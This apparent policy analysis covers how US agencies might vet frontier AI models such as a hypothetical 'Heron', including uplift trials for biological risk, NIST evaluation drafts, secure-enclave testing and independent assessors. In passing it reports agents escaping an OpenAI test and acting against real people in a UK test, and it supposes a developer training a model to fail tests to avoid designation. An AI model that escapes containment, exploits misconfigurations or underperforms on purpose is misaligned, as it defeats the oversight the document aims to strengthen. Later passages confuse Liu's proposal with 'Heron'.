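OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different approach on 30 November. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would raise a limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. As described, this would be an agreement between companies, binding only those that signed unless a government enforced it.

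Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For each word or word fragment in a test passage, the model gives a probability p to the one that actually comes next. Over N fragments:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

If a model gives the correct fragment a probability of 1/2 half the time and 1/8 the other half, its perplexity is 4, which means its average uncertainty equals that of a choice between four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

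Measuring perplexity takes little compute and does not require a set of secret hacking tasks. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that a perplexity limit would push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks. Such training can make a model much better at hacking without improving its predictions of ordinary text. Two versions of Heron could therefore have the same perplexity but pose very different risks, so a perplexity limit could not replace tests of dangerous abilities.

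The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, one of several proposals before Congress, would put oversight in a civilian-led federal framework. Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative and co-sponsor of the bill, told Nolan that the work belonged in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". Conner cites this bill and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to deal with the problems he describes. He wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, provided that it discloses the decision, courts can review it and, potentially, Congress can override it.

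Trahan had also worked with the Republican Jay Obernolte on a draft of the Great American AI Act. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that the draft appeared in the same week in June as OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules. The law firm Pillsbury describes a bipartisan draft from that week, apparently the same one, that would create a federal framework and temporarily override certain state AI laws. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

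The European Union and California already have binding rules, but neither requires developers to get permission before releasing a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines, and it can evaluate a model itself or order its withdrawal from the market. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, relies more on disclosure. Its main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model when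 they release it, including their assessment of catastrophic risks, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. California can fine companies that break these rules, but the act does not set up state testing of models or allow the state to block a release.

### Objections to compulsory vetting

One common objection to binding review is that it would delay releases. The AEI, a free-market think tank, argues that industry standards should grow out of practice, because rules written in advance adapt badly to a fast-moving technology. Supporters can answer that companies already face unpredictable delays. Anthropic lost 19 days of sales of Fable 5 and OpenAI postponed a public launch by 13 days, in neither case under published rules. A law could set a deadline after which the developer may go ahead. But if the testers cannot keep up, the deadline will pass with their work unfinished,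 or officials will ask for more time.

Delay matters more if foreign rivals do not face it. Stratfor warned that the June restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models. In mid-2026 the leading open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. A 30-day review would shorten that lead in the market by 14% to 25%. It need not shorten the lead in capability, because the company can keep developing its next model while the government tests the current one.

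Amodei's waiting period differs because it would slow development itself. A wait of 60 to 90 days would use up between 29% and 75% of a lead of four to seven months, if rivals kept up their pace. Supporters can reply that the wait would apply only before a much stronger model helped to build its successor, when the danger may be greatest. But the objection is still strong here, and it gets stronger each time the wait applies unless other countries adopt something similar.

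Critics also fear regulatory capture, in which large firms shape the rules to keep out competitors. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, who advises Trump, used that term for Amodei's plan. The heads of several rival companies had supported Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown. They may be sincerely worried, or may see that a big company can afford lawyers and evaluators more easily than a start-up can. The effect on small firms depends on the details of the rule. If it covers only the most capable models, as the order does, most start-ups are exempt until they build such a model.

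Keeping the process voluntary also leaves it open to capture, because a few large companies have read the August framework and their smaller competitors have not. Publishing the criteria, whether they are voluntary or binding, would at least remove that advantage.

A related fear is that politicians will abuse the power to review models. The James Madison Institute, another free-market group, argues that an administration that controls a company's access to the market can extract concessions, first on safety and later on what a model may say. Conner, from the other side of politics, imagines the government secretly giving one party's national committee early access to a model before an election. Neither cites a case of this happening. Their examples support limiting the power by law at least as well as they support denying it altogether, because an administration can already make such demands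 in private.

The last main objection is that the government lacks the expertise to judge frontier models. There is some evidence for this: the Commerce centre lost its director, and in June the administration failed to explain what would make a model safe to release. But the centre has completed more than 40 evaluations, though with a lot of help from the companies. Amodei's plan would rely partly on outside testers, and independent assessors have already begun working inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Outside testers can run the tests and explain the results, but an official would still have to decide whether to block a model. Weak expertise is therefore a stronger argument against giving the government a veto now than against making developers submit to tests and publish the findings.

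## Late 2026: measuring whether a model helps people make biological or chemical weapons

Tests for biological and chemical risks, which the order leaves out, have to be indirect because nobody can let volunteers make a weapon to find out whether Heron helped them. To test hacking, a tester can let Heron attack a simulated network and watch whether it gets in.

The quickest test is a set of questions, and models do very well on those. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) notes that the leading model of 2025 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of practical laboratory problems. But the danger depends on what a person can do with the model, which the score doesn't measure. That person may ask the wrong question, miss an error in the answer or be clumsy in a laboratory. They might also have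 found the same answer with a search engine, in which case the model added nothing. NIST uses the term "construct validity" for whether a test measures what people claim it measures, and a virology quiz may be a valid test of knowledge but a poor test of danger.

An uplift study measures how well people perform a task with and without a model's help. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with the model or without it, give both groups the same safe stand-in task, and compare the results. If volunteers chose their own group, the more motivated or able ones might all pick the model, and researchers couldn't separate the effect of the model from the effect of those differences. With random assignment, only chance and the model can explain a gap between the groups, and researchers can calculate how large a gap chance alone would produce.

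### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

Uplift is how much better people do a harmful task with a model than with other available resources. If p₁ is the share who succeed with the model and p₀ the share who succeed without it, researchers can report the difference, p₁ − p₀, or the ratio, p₁ / p₀. Suppose they test Heron on two stand-in tasks:

| Task | Success without Heron | Success with Heron | Difference | Ratio |
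|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1% | 4% | 3 points | 4 |
| Easier | 40% | 60% | 20 points | 1.5 |

Heron quadruples the success rate on the hard task, an increase of three percentage points, and a reader who sees only one of these figures will be misled. If 1,000 people attempt each task, Heron adds 30 successes on the hard one and 200 on the easier one. The percentage-point difference is therefore the better guide to how much extra harm to expect, provided somebody can estimate the number of attempts. The ratio shows how far the model raises a risk above its present level, which matters if a single success would be a catastrophe.

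However, chance can change a ratio a lot when few people succeed. In groups of 100, the hard task's result would be one success in the comparison group and four in the other. One more success in the comparison group would cut the ratio from 4 to 2. Readers can work out either measure if a study publishes both success rates.

### NIST's draft and the choices behind a result

In November 2026 the Commerce centre published SP 2400-801, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, as draft guidance on this kind of study ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence"). NIST's announcement of 24 November, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), calls it an initial public draft, so the text may still change. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027.

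The centre also runs uplift studies of productivity, according to NIST, and in those a high figure is desirable. Whatever the final guidance recommends, anyone who uses the method to study weapons has to choose participants, a comparison group and a task that stands in for making a weapon, and each choice can raise or lower the result.

Most recent studies use novices, because the main fear is that a model could give many untrained people an ability that only a few experts have now. But novices may improve a lot and still be unable to do anything dangerous, while an expert, who already knows much more, may need only a little help. Paid volunteers also differ from attackers, who may be more determined and aren't limited to the length of a study.

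The usual comparison group can use the internet but not AI. This is getting harder to arrange because search engines now put AI answers above their results, and researchers have to block them. The comparison is also slightly dated, because anyone can now download a capable model. The developer Reflection instead compared its new model, Beam, with Kimi K3. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which ten people used Beam and ten used K3 to write a plan for making a biological weapon, with no access to a laboratory. The aim was to learn what Beam's release would add to the help K3 already gives.

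This is a sensible question for a release decision, but it can hide a slow rise in risk. If each of five successive models makes people 1.2 times as likely to succeed as the one before, success rises from 5% to more than 12%, even though each increase looks small. To notice this, testers would need to return to a fixed comparison group from time to time.

The stand-in task has to be safe to run and describe, but close enough to the real task to be informative. Any stand-in leaves something out, so a volunteer who passes may still be unable to buy the materials or equip a laboratory, and one who fails might have succeeded with more time.

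### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest public trial of novices doing real laboratory work took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They assigned 77 to use the internet and the best language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers.

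Each participant had up to 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together represented the skills needed to make a virus. Participants got safety training but no instruction in the techniques, and had to work out which materials to use. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, so they couldn't later choose the most striking result as the main one. These precautions are more important because two of the trial's funders had seats on its advisory board, and one of them was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers.

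The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The difference is −1.4 percentage points, with an interval of very roughly −10 to +7. It would be accurate for a company to report that its models added at most seven points, and for a critic to report that the trial had not ruled out a doubling of the completion rate.

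Other results lean towards a modest benefit. On the core task that people found easiest, 68.8% succeeded with the models and 55.3% without, a gap that just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). People with the models also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers added a pooled analysis, which estimated that the success rate on a typical task of this kind was 1.42 times as high with the models as without them. The 95% interval, 0.74 to 2.62, includes no effect.

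The main result is imprecise partly because so few participants succeeded. Hong and colleagues designed the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the core tasks. Actual completion was so low that they calculate the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but it does little to confirm or rule out a moderate one.

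### Bad hands or bad advice?

Many people took the result as evidence that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and cannot easily get from text. The trial offers some support for this. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and people who used the models more did not do better on the easiest core task. The model group's faith in the models also fell between weeks two and eight.

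In November 2026 the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND published a reanalysis that complicates this reading. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the model group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for one core task. Before any work by hand, participants had to pick the right materials from a list, which someone can do at a computer. The original study had recorded 56 of them as asking for the right materials, but only 12 went on to succeed, so lack of manual skill looked like the main obstacle.

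But many of the 56 had asked for several materials, only some of which were right. The notebooks showed that 27 people in the model group used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four more chose an unsuitable method. That left 29 who could have succeeded. Twelve of 29 is 41%, about twice the 21% from the original count.

The 41% is probably an upper bound, because people who chose correctly may have been more careful, and nobody knows how the others would have done with the right materials. Still, the models' mistakes clearly ruined some participants' chance of success, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. The newer models also handle badly written questions better. The null result of 2025 may therefore not hold for Heron, though nobody can be sure until novices repeat the work with a current model.

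### Larger gains at the computer

When the whole task takes place on a screen, novices gain far more. Zhang and colleagues tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten had non-scientific backgrounds and answered written questions, alternating between using several language models and using none. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did one long task, and the researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without models.

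Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had answered four of the problem sets without AI, and the novices with models beat them on three.

The 4.16 figure can hardly be a simple average of the gains, because the biggest gain on any one problem set was about fourfold. It may be a ratio of odds, which is larger than the ratio of success rates. For example, if success rises from 20% to 50%, the success rate is 2.5 times as high, but the odds rise fourfold, from one-to-four to one-to-one. Either way, the interval lies well above 1.

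The study has other weaknesses. Participants knew whether they had a model, some found a few of the questions online, and the ten who alternated did so in a fixed rather than random order. But everyone who attempted the hardest design problem received the key published paper, which probably narrowed the gap.

The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which means that some participants turned a good answer into a worse one. The measured uplift is therefore a low estimate for anyone who simply copies what the model writes. Most participants (89.6%) reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

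These results are consistent with the laboratory trial. A model can do most of a written task itself, but a person has to carry out its advice in a laboratory, and some of that advice was wrong in 2025. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, also concludes that uplift may be much larger for digital analysis than for physical work.

But written tasks did not always show a gain. The review describes an OpenAI trial of GPT-4 with 100 participants, which found at most a mild improvement that could have been chance. A RAND exercise, in which teams planned a biological attack on paper, found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. Both studies used much weaker models than those of 2026. The RAND exercise also had only 15 teams, according to a table in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026).

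Most of the studies in that table concern biology alone. An exception is a 2024 Anthropic trial with 30 experts, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics and found no significant uplift. There is much less public evidence about chemical weapons, and the biology results may not carry over, because the materials, the skills and the points at which a beginner gets stuck are all different.

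### How many people a trial needs

Suppose 20% of novices succeed at a stand-in task without Heron, and officials want to know whether Heron raises that to 35%. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if Heron makes no difference. They also want 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The usual approximate formula for the number of people in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

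The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The term in square brackets is the random variation in the two groups, and the denominator is the square of the difference that officials hope to detect. The required sample is therefore 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.2275) / 0.0225, or about 135 people in each group and 270 in all.

Rarer successes push the number up quickly:

| Success without Heron | Success with Heron | People in each group |
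|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | about 80 |
| 20% | 35% | about 135 |
| 5% | 10% | about 430 |
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |

Three of the four rows show a doubling, but the last requires nearly 30 times as many people as the first. This is a problem for weapons research because fewer novices will complete a stand-in task the more closely it resembles the real one. Hong and colleagues ran into this problem and scored partial progress, which provides more information from each participant. But researchers who do this must decide how much danger an unfinished attempt indicates.

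### What fits into 30 days

The order's 30-day review covers hacking, and developers don't have to allow the same time for biology. But a company that has set a launch date is unlikely to offer much more, so a month is a reasonable estimate of the time available for biology testing.

A laboratory trial does not fit into 30 days. The Cambridge trial took eight weeks for 153 people, working in morning and afternoon shifts. A laboratory of that size would need two rounds, or 16 weeks, for 270 people, plus time to recruit them, obtain ethical approval and analyse the results. Cutting the trial to 30 days would mean that fewer people finished, so the researchers would need even larger groups.

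The developer could start months earlier with an unfinished version of Heron. If that version already gives dangerous uplift, the developer would find out in time to act. If it doesn't, the result would be only mildly reassuring, because the finished model still might.

A trial on computers could just about fit. If 270 people each spent 13 hours on a task, they could finish the total of about 3,500 hours in a week or two. Recruiting them, getting approval, writing the tasks and finding qualified graders would all have to happen before the month began. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 people with experience of uplift studies, describes standard libraries of tasks and test systems with recorded versions as emerging solutions. With those in place, a government could keep a panel of volunteers ready to test each new model as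 it arrived, though the trial would still not measure what they could do in hands-on work.

Reflection's trial of Beam was even smaller. By the formula above, ten people in each group would give 80% power only for a rise from 20% to about 73%, and the formula overstates power for groups that small. Reflection scored each plan against 14 indicators instead of a single pass or fail, which helps somewhat. The company acknowledges that the results are not statistically significant and that one person's work can shift a group's average considerably. It says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

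Small trials can still affect a decision if the developer doesn't wait for proof. Zhang and colleagues write that Anthropic's own trials with novices, some with only eight to ten participants, found notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon. That finding contributed to the company's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections in 2025. Acting on weak evidence is reasonable when the precaution is a small burden compared with the harm, but dropping the precaution because of a null result from ten people is much harder to defend.

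The fastest option is to test the model without volunteers. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark in November 2026 with 100 routine tasks in which an AI agent interprets raw laboratory data. OpenAI built it to help scientists, but testers could use similar tasks to check whether Heron still makes the kinds of mistakes that held back the novices of 2025. If it doesn't, testers should stop relying on the old null result. They would still have to guess how many more people would succeed with the better advice. In 2025, models that beat most virologists on a benchmark made no clear difference to whether beginners finished the work.

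## July to December 2026: the standards NIST has drafted and those vetting still lacks

NIST wrote or helped write several documents on AI testing in the second half of 2026, including the uplift draft. An official deciding about Heron could take useful methods from them but would still have to improvise much of the procedure, including the threshold.

### Guidelines, binding rules and accredited tests

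NIST guidelines are voluntary. The agency usually publishes a draft, takes comments for two or three months and then revises the text. A guideline becomes legally binding only through something else, such as a statute that refers to it or a contract that includes it. According to NIST, the Commerce centre has an agreement with the General Services Administration to support AI evaluation during federal procurement, so some of the centre's methods may become conditions for selling AI to the federal government.

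A standard in the strict sense requires wider agreement. *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026), a report for NIST, uses the usual international definition of a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that provides rules or guidelines for repeated use. NIST tries to speed up this process by giving standards committees early texts called "zero drafts", one of which concerns AI testing. If the international AI subcommittee adopts that draft, NIST expects to have no more influence over the result than a typical contributor.

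Binding rules come from a legislature or an agency it has empowered, and breaking them carries a penalty. In an accredited test, a laboratory that an outside body has judged competent checks whether a product meets a published requirement. NIST accredits laboratories that test encryption modules, for example, but none of its documents discussed here sets up anything similar for the dangerous abilities of frontier models.

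### The documents published since July

On 24 July NIST (2026) launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which tests models on data their developers have never seen. Data owners submit an unpublished dataset and a task, and developers volunteer their models. NIST runs the models in an isolated environment and publishes the scores, with their uncertainty, on a leaderboard. AITE deals with contamination more thoroughly than advice to testers can, because developers can't train on the test data beforehand.

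NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* began with three tests and results for a single model. The tasks involve analysing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety, and so far none concerns weapons or hacking. NIST hopes to offer hundreds of tests eventually and to protect sensitive but unclassified data, which would still exclude classified tasks. The programme takes models in order of arrival, as capacity allows, so it would be poorly suited to a 30-day review. NIST also cautions in its *FAQs* that results may not carry over to new data and that a score is not an endorsement.

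NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026; NIST AI 200-2) followed on 7 August. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. As in a decathlon, a system goes through a series of "events", which produce data on the organisation's questions. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists four stages: an organisation states its objectives, decides what to measure, runs the tests, and works out what the results mean for its decision. NIST took comments until 6 October.

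The framework is meant for nearly every kind of AI system, so it has no list of tests that every system must pass. Marks, a risk consultant, approves of this and of NIST's warning about Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target. The warning is sound advice for a company buying a chatbot. In vetting, however, the lack of required tests means that the NSA and the Commerce centre could each use the framework to assess Heron with different objectives and tasks, and reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

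In October, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test capable agents. gHale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, notes that they are especially relevant to models before release and models with reduced safeguards, which government testers often receive. Several would have been useful before the July escape from OpenAI's test. Under the practices, operators should give agents only the access they need, restrict them to approved sites where possible, and limit communication between them to intended channels. Operators should expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. They should also have a quick way to shut agents down and notify the government after an incident.

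The guidance covers "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's controls. If a criminal orders Heron to break into a hospital, or tricks it with hidden instructions, the three agencies would count Heron's actions as instructed. The guidance is therefore much more about accidents than misuse. The agencies leave a system for scoring the severity of incidents to future work, and none of the ten practices concerns whether a developer should release a model that has misbehaved in a test.

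*Best Practice*, the July guide on automated testing from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is for outside evaluators who use existing tests. Besides safeguards and uplift studies, it excludes the design of new tests, assessments that need specialist experts, and propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Vetting needs at least some of these. The network also warns that automatic grading can push evaluators towards abilities that a machine can easily score and away from those they want to measure.

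NIST AI 800-1, the oldest of the drafts and the closest to vetting, advises developers on managing the risk that people will deliberately misuse their models. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Guidelines* (2024) page lists a second public draft, with comments due by 15 March 2025. Almost 21 months after that deadline, NIST's list of announcements from the Commerce centre still showed no final version. The change of administration may explain part of the delay, since the draft's title refers to "dual-use foundation models", the term used in President Biden's revoked order.

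### Heron from submission to verdict

Suppose Heron's developer asks the government for a determination on 1 March. The agencies treat a model as dangerous if it can solve at least 65% of a certain kind of hacking task, and they have 100 such tasks. The rule and all of Heron's results here are invented.

The developer hands over a copy of Heron and keeps training its own, so by mid-March the two differ. A standard for version and access would specify how to identify the exact copy tested, for instance by a hash of its weights, and what the developer must supply with it, such as a version without safeguards. NIST's agreements with developers allow testing before and after release, but each covers only one company, and no common minimum is public.

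Next, the testers secure their test environment. They can use the October guidance, but the work takes time. Britain's AI Security Institute paused its riskiest hacking evaluations after agents acted against real people in one of its tests. It reported the incident in August and could resume most evaluation activity only around the end of September, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Several of its teams worked on the changes, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. A similar interruption in March could easily use up all the time for Heron's review.

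The tasks come from the order's classified benchmark, so outsiders don't know whether they resemble attacks on hospitals. No rule requires biology tasks, although NIST now has its draft on uplift studies. The next choice is elicitation, which can decide whether a model crosses the threshold. Heron solves 58 of the 100 tasks with 10 million tokens per attempt, which puts it below the threshold, and 66 with 50 million, which puts it above. NIST's AI 800-2 draft and the international guide both include advice on elicitation, but neither specifies how much computing is enough. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls it an open research question whether tests that use less computing count as good practice.

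The testers use the larger budget and report 66. How often would their rule give the wrong answer? Assume that the tasks are a random sample of all tasks of this kind, and that each gives a clear pass or fail. A dangerous model could solve 70% of all such tasks and a harmless one 60%:

| Rule | Chance of clearing the dangerous model | Chance of holding back the harmless one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, hold back at 65 passes or more | 12% | 18% |
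| 100 tasks, hold back at 60 passes or more | 1% | 54% |
| 400 tasks, hold back at 260 passes or more | 1% | 2% |

With 100 tasks, officials can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other, while 400 tasks let them reduce both at roughly four times the cost. The statistical methods in AI 800-3 help testers estimate these risks for real benchmarks, where the assumptions are messier. But someone still has to decide how many dangerous models may pass for each harmless one held back, and no agency has published an answer.

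The actual threshold is classified, so outsiders can't judge whether the agencies have good evidence for it. The think tank IAPS notes that the agencies only have to consult NIST, which gives NIST little say over the threshold.

The developer now says that the public version of Heron will have filters that block nearly all hacking requests. The order doesn't cover whether that should change the verdict. A standard would specify how long and how hard testers must try to get past the filters, and whether good safeguards can offset a high capability score. Safeguards shouldn't offset the score for a model with public weights, since users can remove them. AI 800-1 is probably the closest to such a standard, because it concerns managing misuse, but it is advice to developers and still a draft.

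On 28 March the agencies tell the developer that Heron is a covered frontier model. Marks suggests four questions for anyone who relies on an evaluation: what the testers wanted to learn, why they chose those measures, what assumptions or limits affected the results, and what they did not test. For Heron, the answer to the last question would be that nobody had tested it on biology. AI 800-2 includes advice on reporting benchmark results, but nobody has published a format for reporting a vetting verdict.

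The developer suspects that Heron looked up some of its answers online. If the testers recounted two of the 66 successes as failures for that reason, the score would fall to 64 and Heron would no longer be covered. But the developer can't read the classified transcripts, and the order provides no second panel to recount the successes. The developer also has no licence refusal to appeal, because section 3 doesn't authorise licensing (Tom's Hardware, *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*). Being covered still matters to the company, because it involves the government in choosing early customers.

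Trusted partners get Heron in April. In May the developer trains it further, and in June adds a tool that lets the same model work unattended for days. The tool may raise Heron's hacking ability more than the extra training does, even though it doesn't change the weights. A retesting standard would have to cover both updates without requiring a new review for every minor fix. The Commerce centre's agreements permit tests after release, but no public rule determines which changes require one.

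| Step | What a standard would settle | Situation in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and access | Which copy was tested and what the developer must supply | Separate agreements; no public minimum |
| Secure test environment | How to contain agents and respond to incidents | Voluntary guidance since October |
| Tasks | Which attacks and risks the test must represent | Classified for hacking; draft advice on choosing benchmarks and on uplift studies |
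| Elicitation effort | Minimum computing, attempts and tools | Advice on method; no minimum |
| Acceptable error rates | How often a verdict may be wrong in each direction | Statistical methods exist; no published rates |
| Threshold | Which score triggers a measure, and why | Classified for hacking; none in the order for biology or chemistry |
| Treatment of safeguards | How to test them and how much they count | No standard for testers; AI 800-1 still a draft |
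| Report format | What a verdict must disclose, including gaps | Draft advice for benchmarks only |
| Retesting after updates | Which changes need a new review | None |
| Appeal | Who can recheck a result, and on what evidence | None |

NIST has written the most about running tests and the least about using the results to make decisions, partly because it is a measurement agency with no mandate to decide how much risk the public should bear. The agencies that make those decisions under voluntary vetting have published almost nothing.

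### Secret tasks, public methods

If the tasks are public, developers can train on them, perhaps by accident, and a model's score then rises faster than its ability. A company that wanted to avoid designation could also train its model to fail those tasks. If the tasks are secret, outsiders can't find the faulty ones. OpenAI's July test, for example, included impossible tasks.

The methods need less secrecy than the tasks, so the conflict is less severe than it looks. An agency could publish the number of tasks, the token budget, its rule on cheating and the error rates it accepts while keeping every task secret. AITE works roughly like this, with hidden data but public metrics and scores. The agency could also publish a hash of the task set before a review, as Anthropic does for unpatched software flaws, so that it couldn't quietly swap tasks afterwards. It could release hacking tasks once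 vendors have patched the flaws in them, but it would have to keep questions about nuclear weapons secret indefinitely.

Some of the threshold could be public too. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes that officials keep the benchmark classified but publish a regularly updated screen, based on computing or capability, so that developers know whether they will be reviewed. Export-control officials already screen with public measures such as processor speed. A computing screen would be as crude as the one in Biden's order, and developers could keep their models just below a capability screen. But developers must now ask whether their models are covered without knowing the criteria, so even a crude screen would help a small company that was not at the August briefing a lot.

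### Protecting the developer's secrets as well

The developer also wants to keep its model's weights secret. In an ordinary test, either the company gives its model to the testers and risks a leak, or the testers send their questions to the company's computers and risk revealing the test. In March 2026 the Commerce centre signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for computing on data that its owners don't want to share. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), they will study how to test AI systems when the model, data or benchmark must stay confidential for national security or other reasons.

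A pilot with OpenMined's software suggests how this could work. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced it for Google DeepMind in August, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ran in an enclave, a sealed part of the hardware designed so that even the computer's operator can't read what is inside. The auditing group AVERI tested the model with unpublished questions from the benchmarking organisation MLCommons, and then Singapore's AI safety institute tested it with its own unpublished questions. Each side submitted its confidential material and approved the code that would run, and the model answered the questions inside the enclave. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers never saw the weights, and Google saw neither the questions nor the answers.

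This was an advance on a 2024 trial by Anthropic and UK AISI, which used GPT-2, an old public model, and public biology questions, so neither side risked exposing a secret. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* treats that trial mainly as a way to find out where robust security ended.

With such a system, the NSA could test Heron on classified tasks without showing them to the developer, and the weights wouldn't have to sit on a federal computer, where the Congressional Research Service fears they might attract attackers. The enclave could also record a hash of the weights to establish which version the agencies had tested. But the pilot used sets of questions, and a test in which Heron spends hours controlling tools in a simulated network would be harder to keep inside an enclave. The pilot's enclaves also ran on Google's own cloud, and the NSA might not trust a commercial data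 centre with its tasks. Keeping the tasks and weights secret also doesn't improve the tasks, and it may make bad ones harder to spot.

### Independent assessors

Someone outside the deciding agencies could look for bad tasks on the public's behalf. In her October proposal for the Federation of American Scientists, Mingyan Liu suggests giving this work to federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs), which do research for the government under long-term contracts. She names four candidates that have worked on AI and cybersecurity: MITRE's national security centre, a centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess.

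Heron bases her proposal on FedRAMP, the programme through which the US government authorises cloud services. An outside assessor examines a cloud company's security, and a federal agency decides whether to authorise the service. Under Heron's proposal, a research centre would check how the NSA had applied its benchmark, and cleared federal agencies would still decide whether the AI model was covered.

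Liu accepts that this would take extra time and resources, but considers it manageable because the centres already have Defense Department contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. Time is a bigger problem than she allows. If a centre needed ten days to rerun part of the tests, the agencies would have only 20 of their 30 days left for their own work. Doing both at once would save time but require more computing power and more of the few people who can run such tests.

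Two other weaknesses have less to do with cost. FedRAMP assessors work from a published list of security controls, whereas Heron's assessor would be checking a secret test against a secret threshold. The assessor could catch a scoring error, but could do little about a poorly chosen threshold unless the agencies also let it question their reasons. The centres are also less independent of the government than they are of developers. The Defense Department would choose them, and Liu counts their existing relationships with the benchmarking agencies as an advantage, but those relationships might make a centre reluctant to tell the NSA that it was wrong.

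An assessor under another department would be better placed to do that. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a new research centre for the Commerce Department. The centre would improve how AI models are measured and evaluated, and could compete with industry for staff. But Congress or the department would first have to create it, while Liu's four candidates already exist. A reasonable compromise would be to start with one of the four and require it to publish an unclassified summary of any disagreement with the NSA.

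### Whether standards can keep up

NIST's drafting may be too slow for an industry in which a new frontier model appears every few weeks. AI 800-1 and AI 800-2 were both still drafts in early December. The zero draft on AI testing is further behind. NIST asked for comments on an outline by 12 September 2025, and the latest step recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology standard on AI testing* is the processing of those comments. NIST expects the finished zero draft to contain no detailed test methods. Lane writes that AI standards often trail the technology they cover, and that there is no shared way to measure whether they achieve their aims.

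Setting standards faster would also have drawbacks. If NIST had fixed a limit of 10 million tokens per attempt in 2025, when higher limits made little difference, testers following it in 2026 would have missed hacking abilities that appeared only at 50 million.

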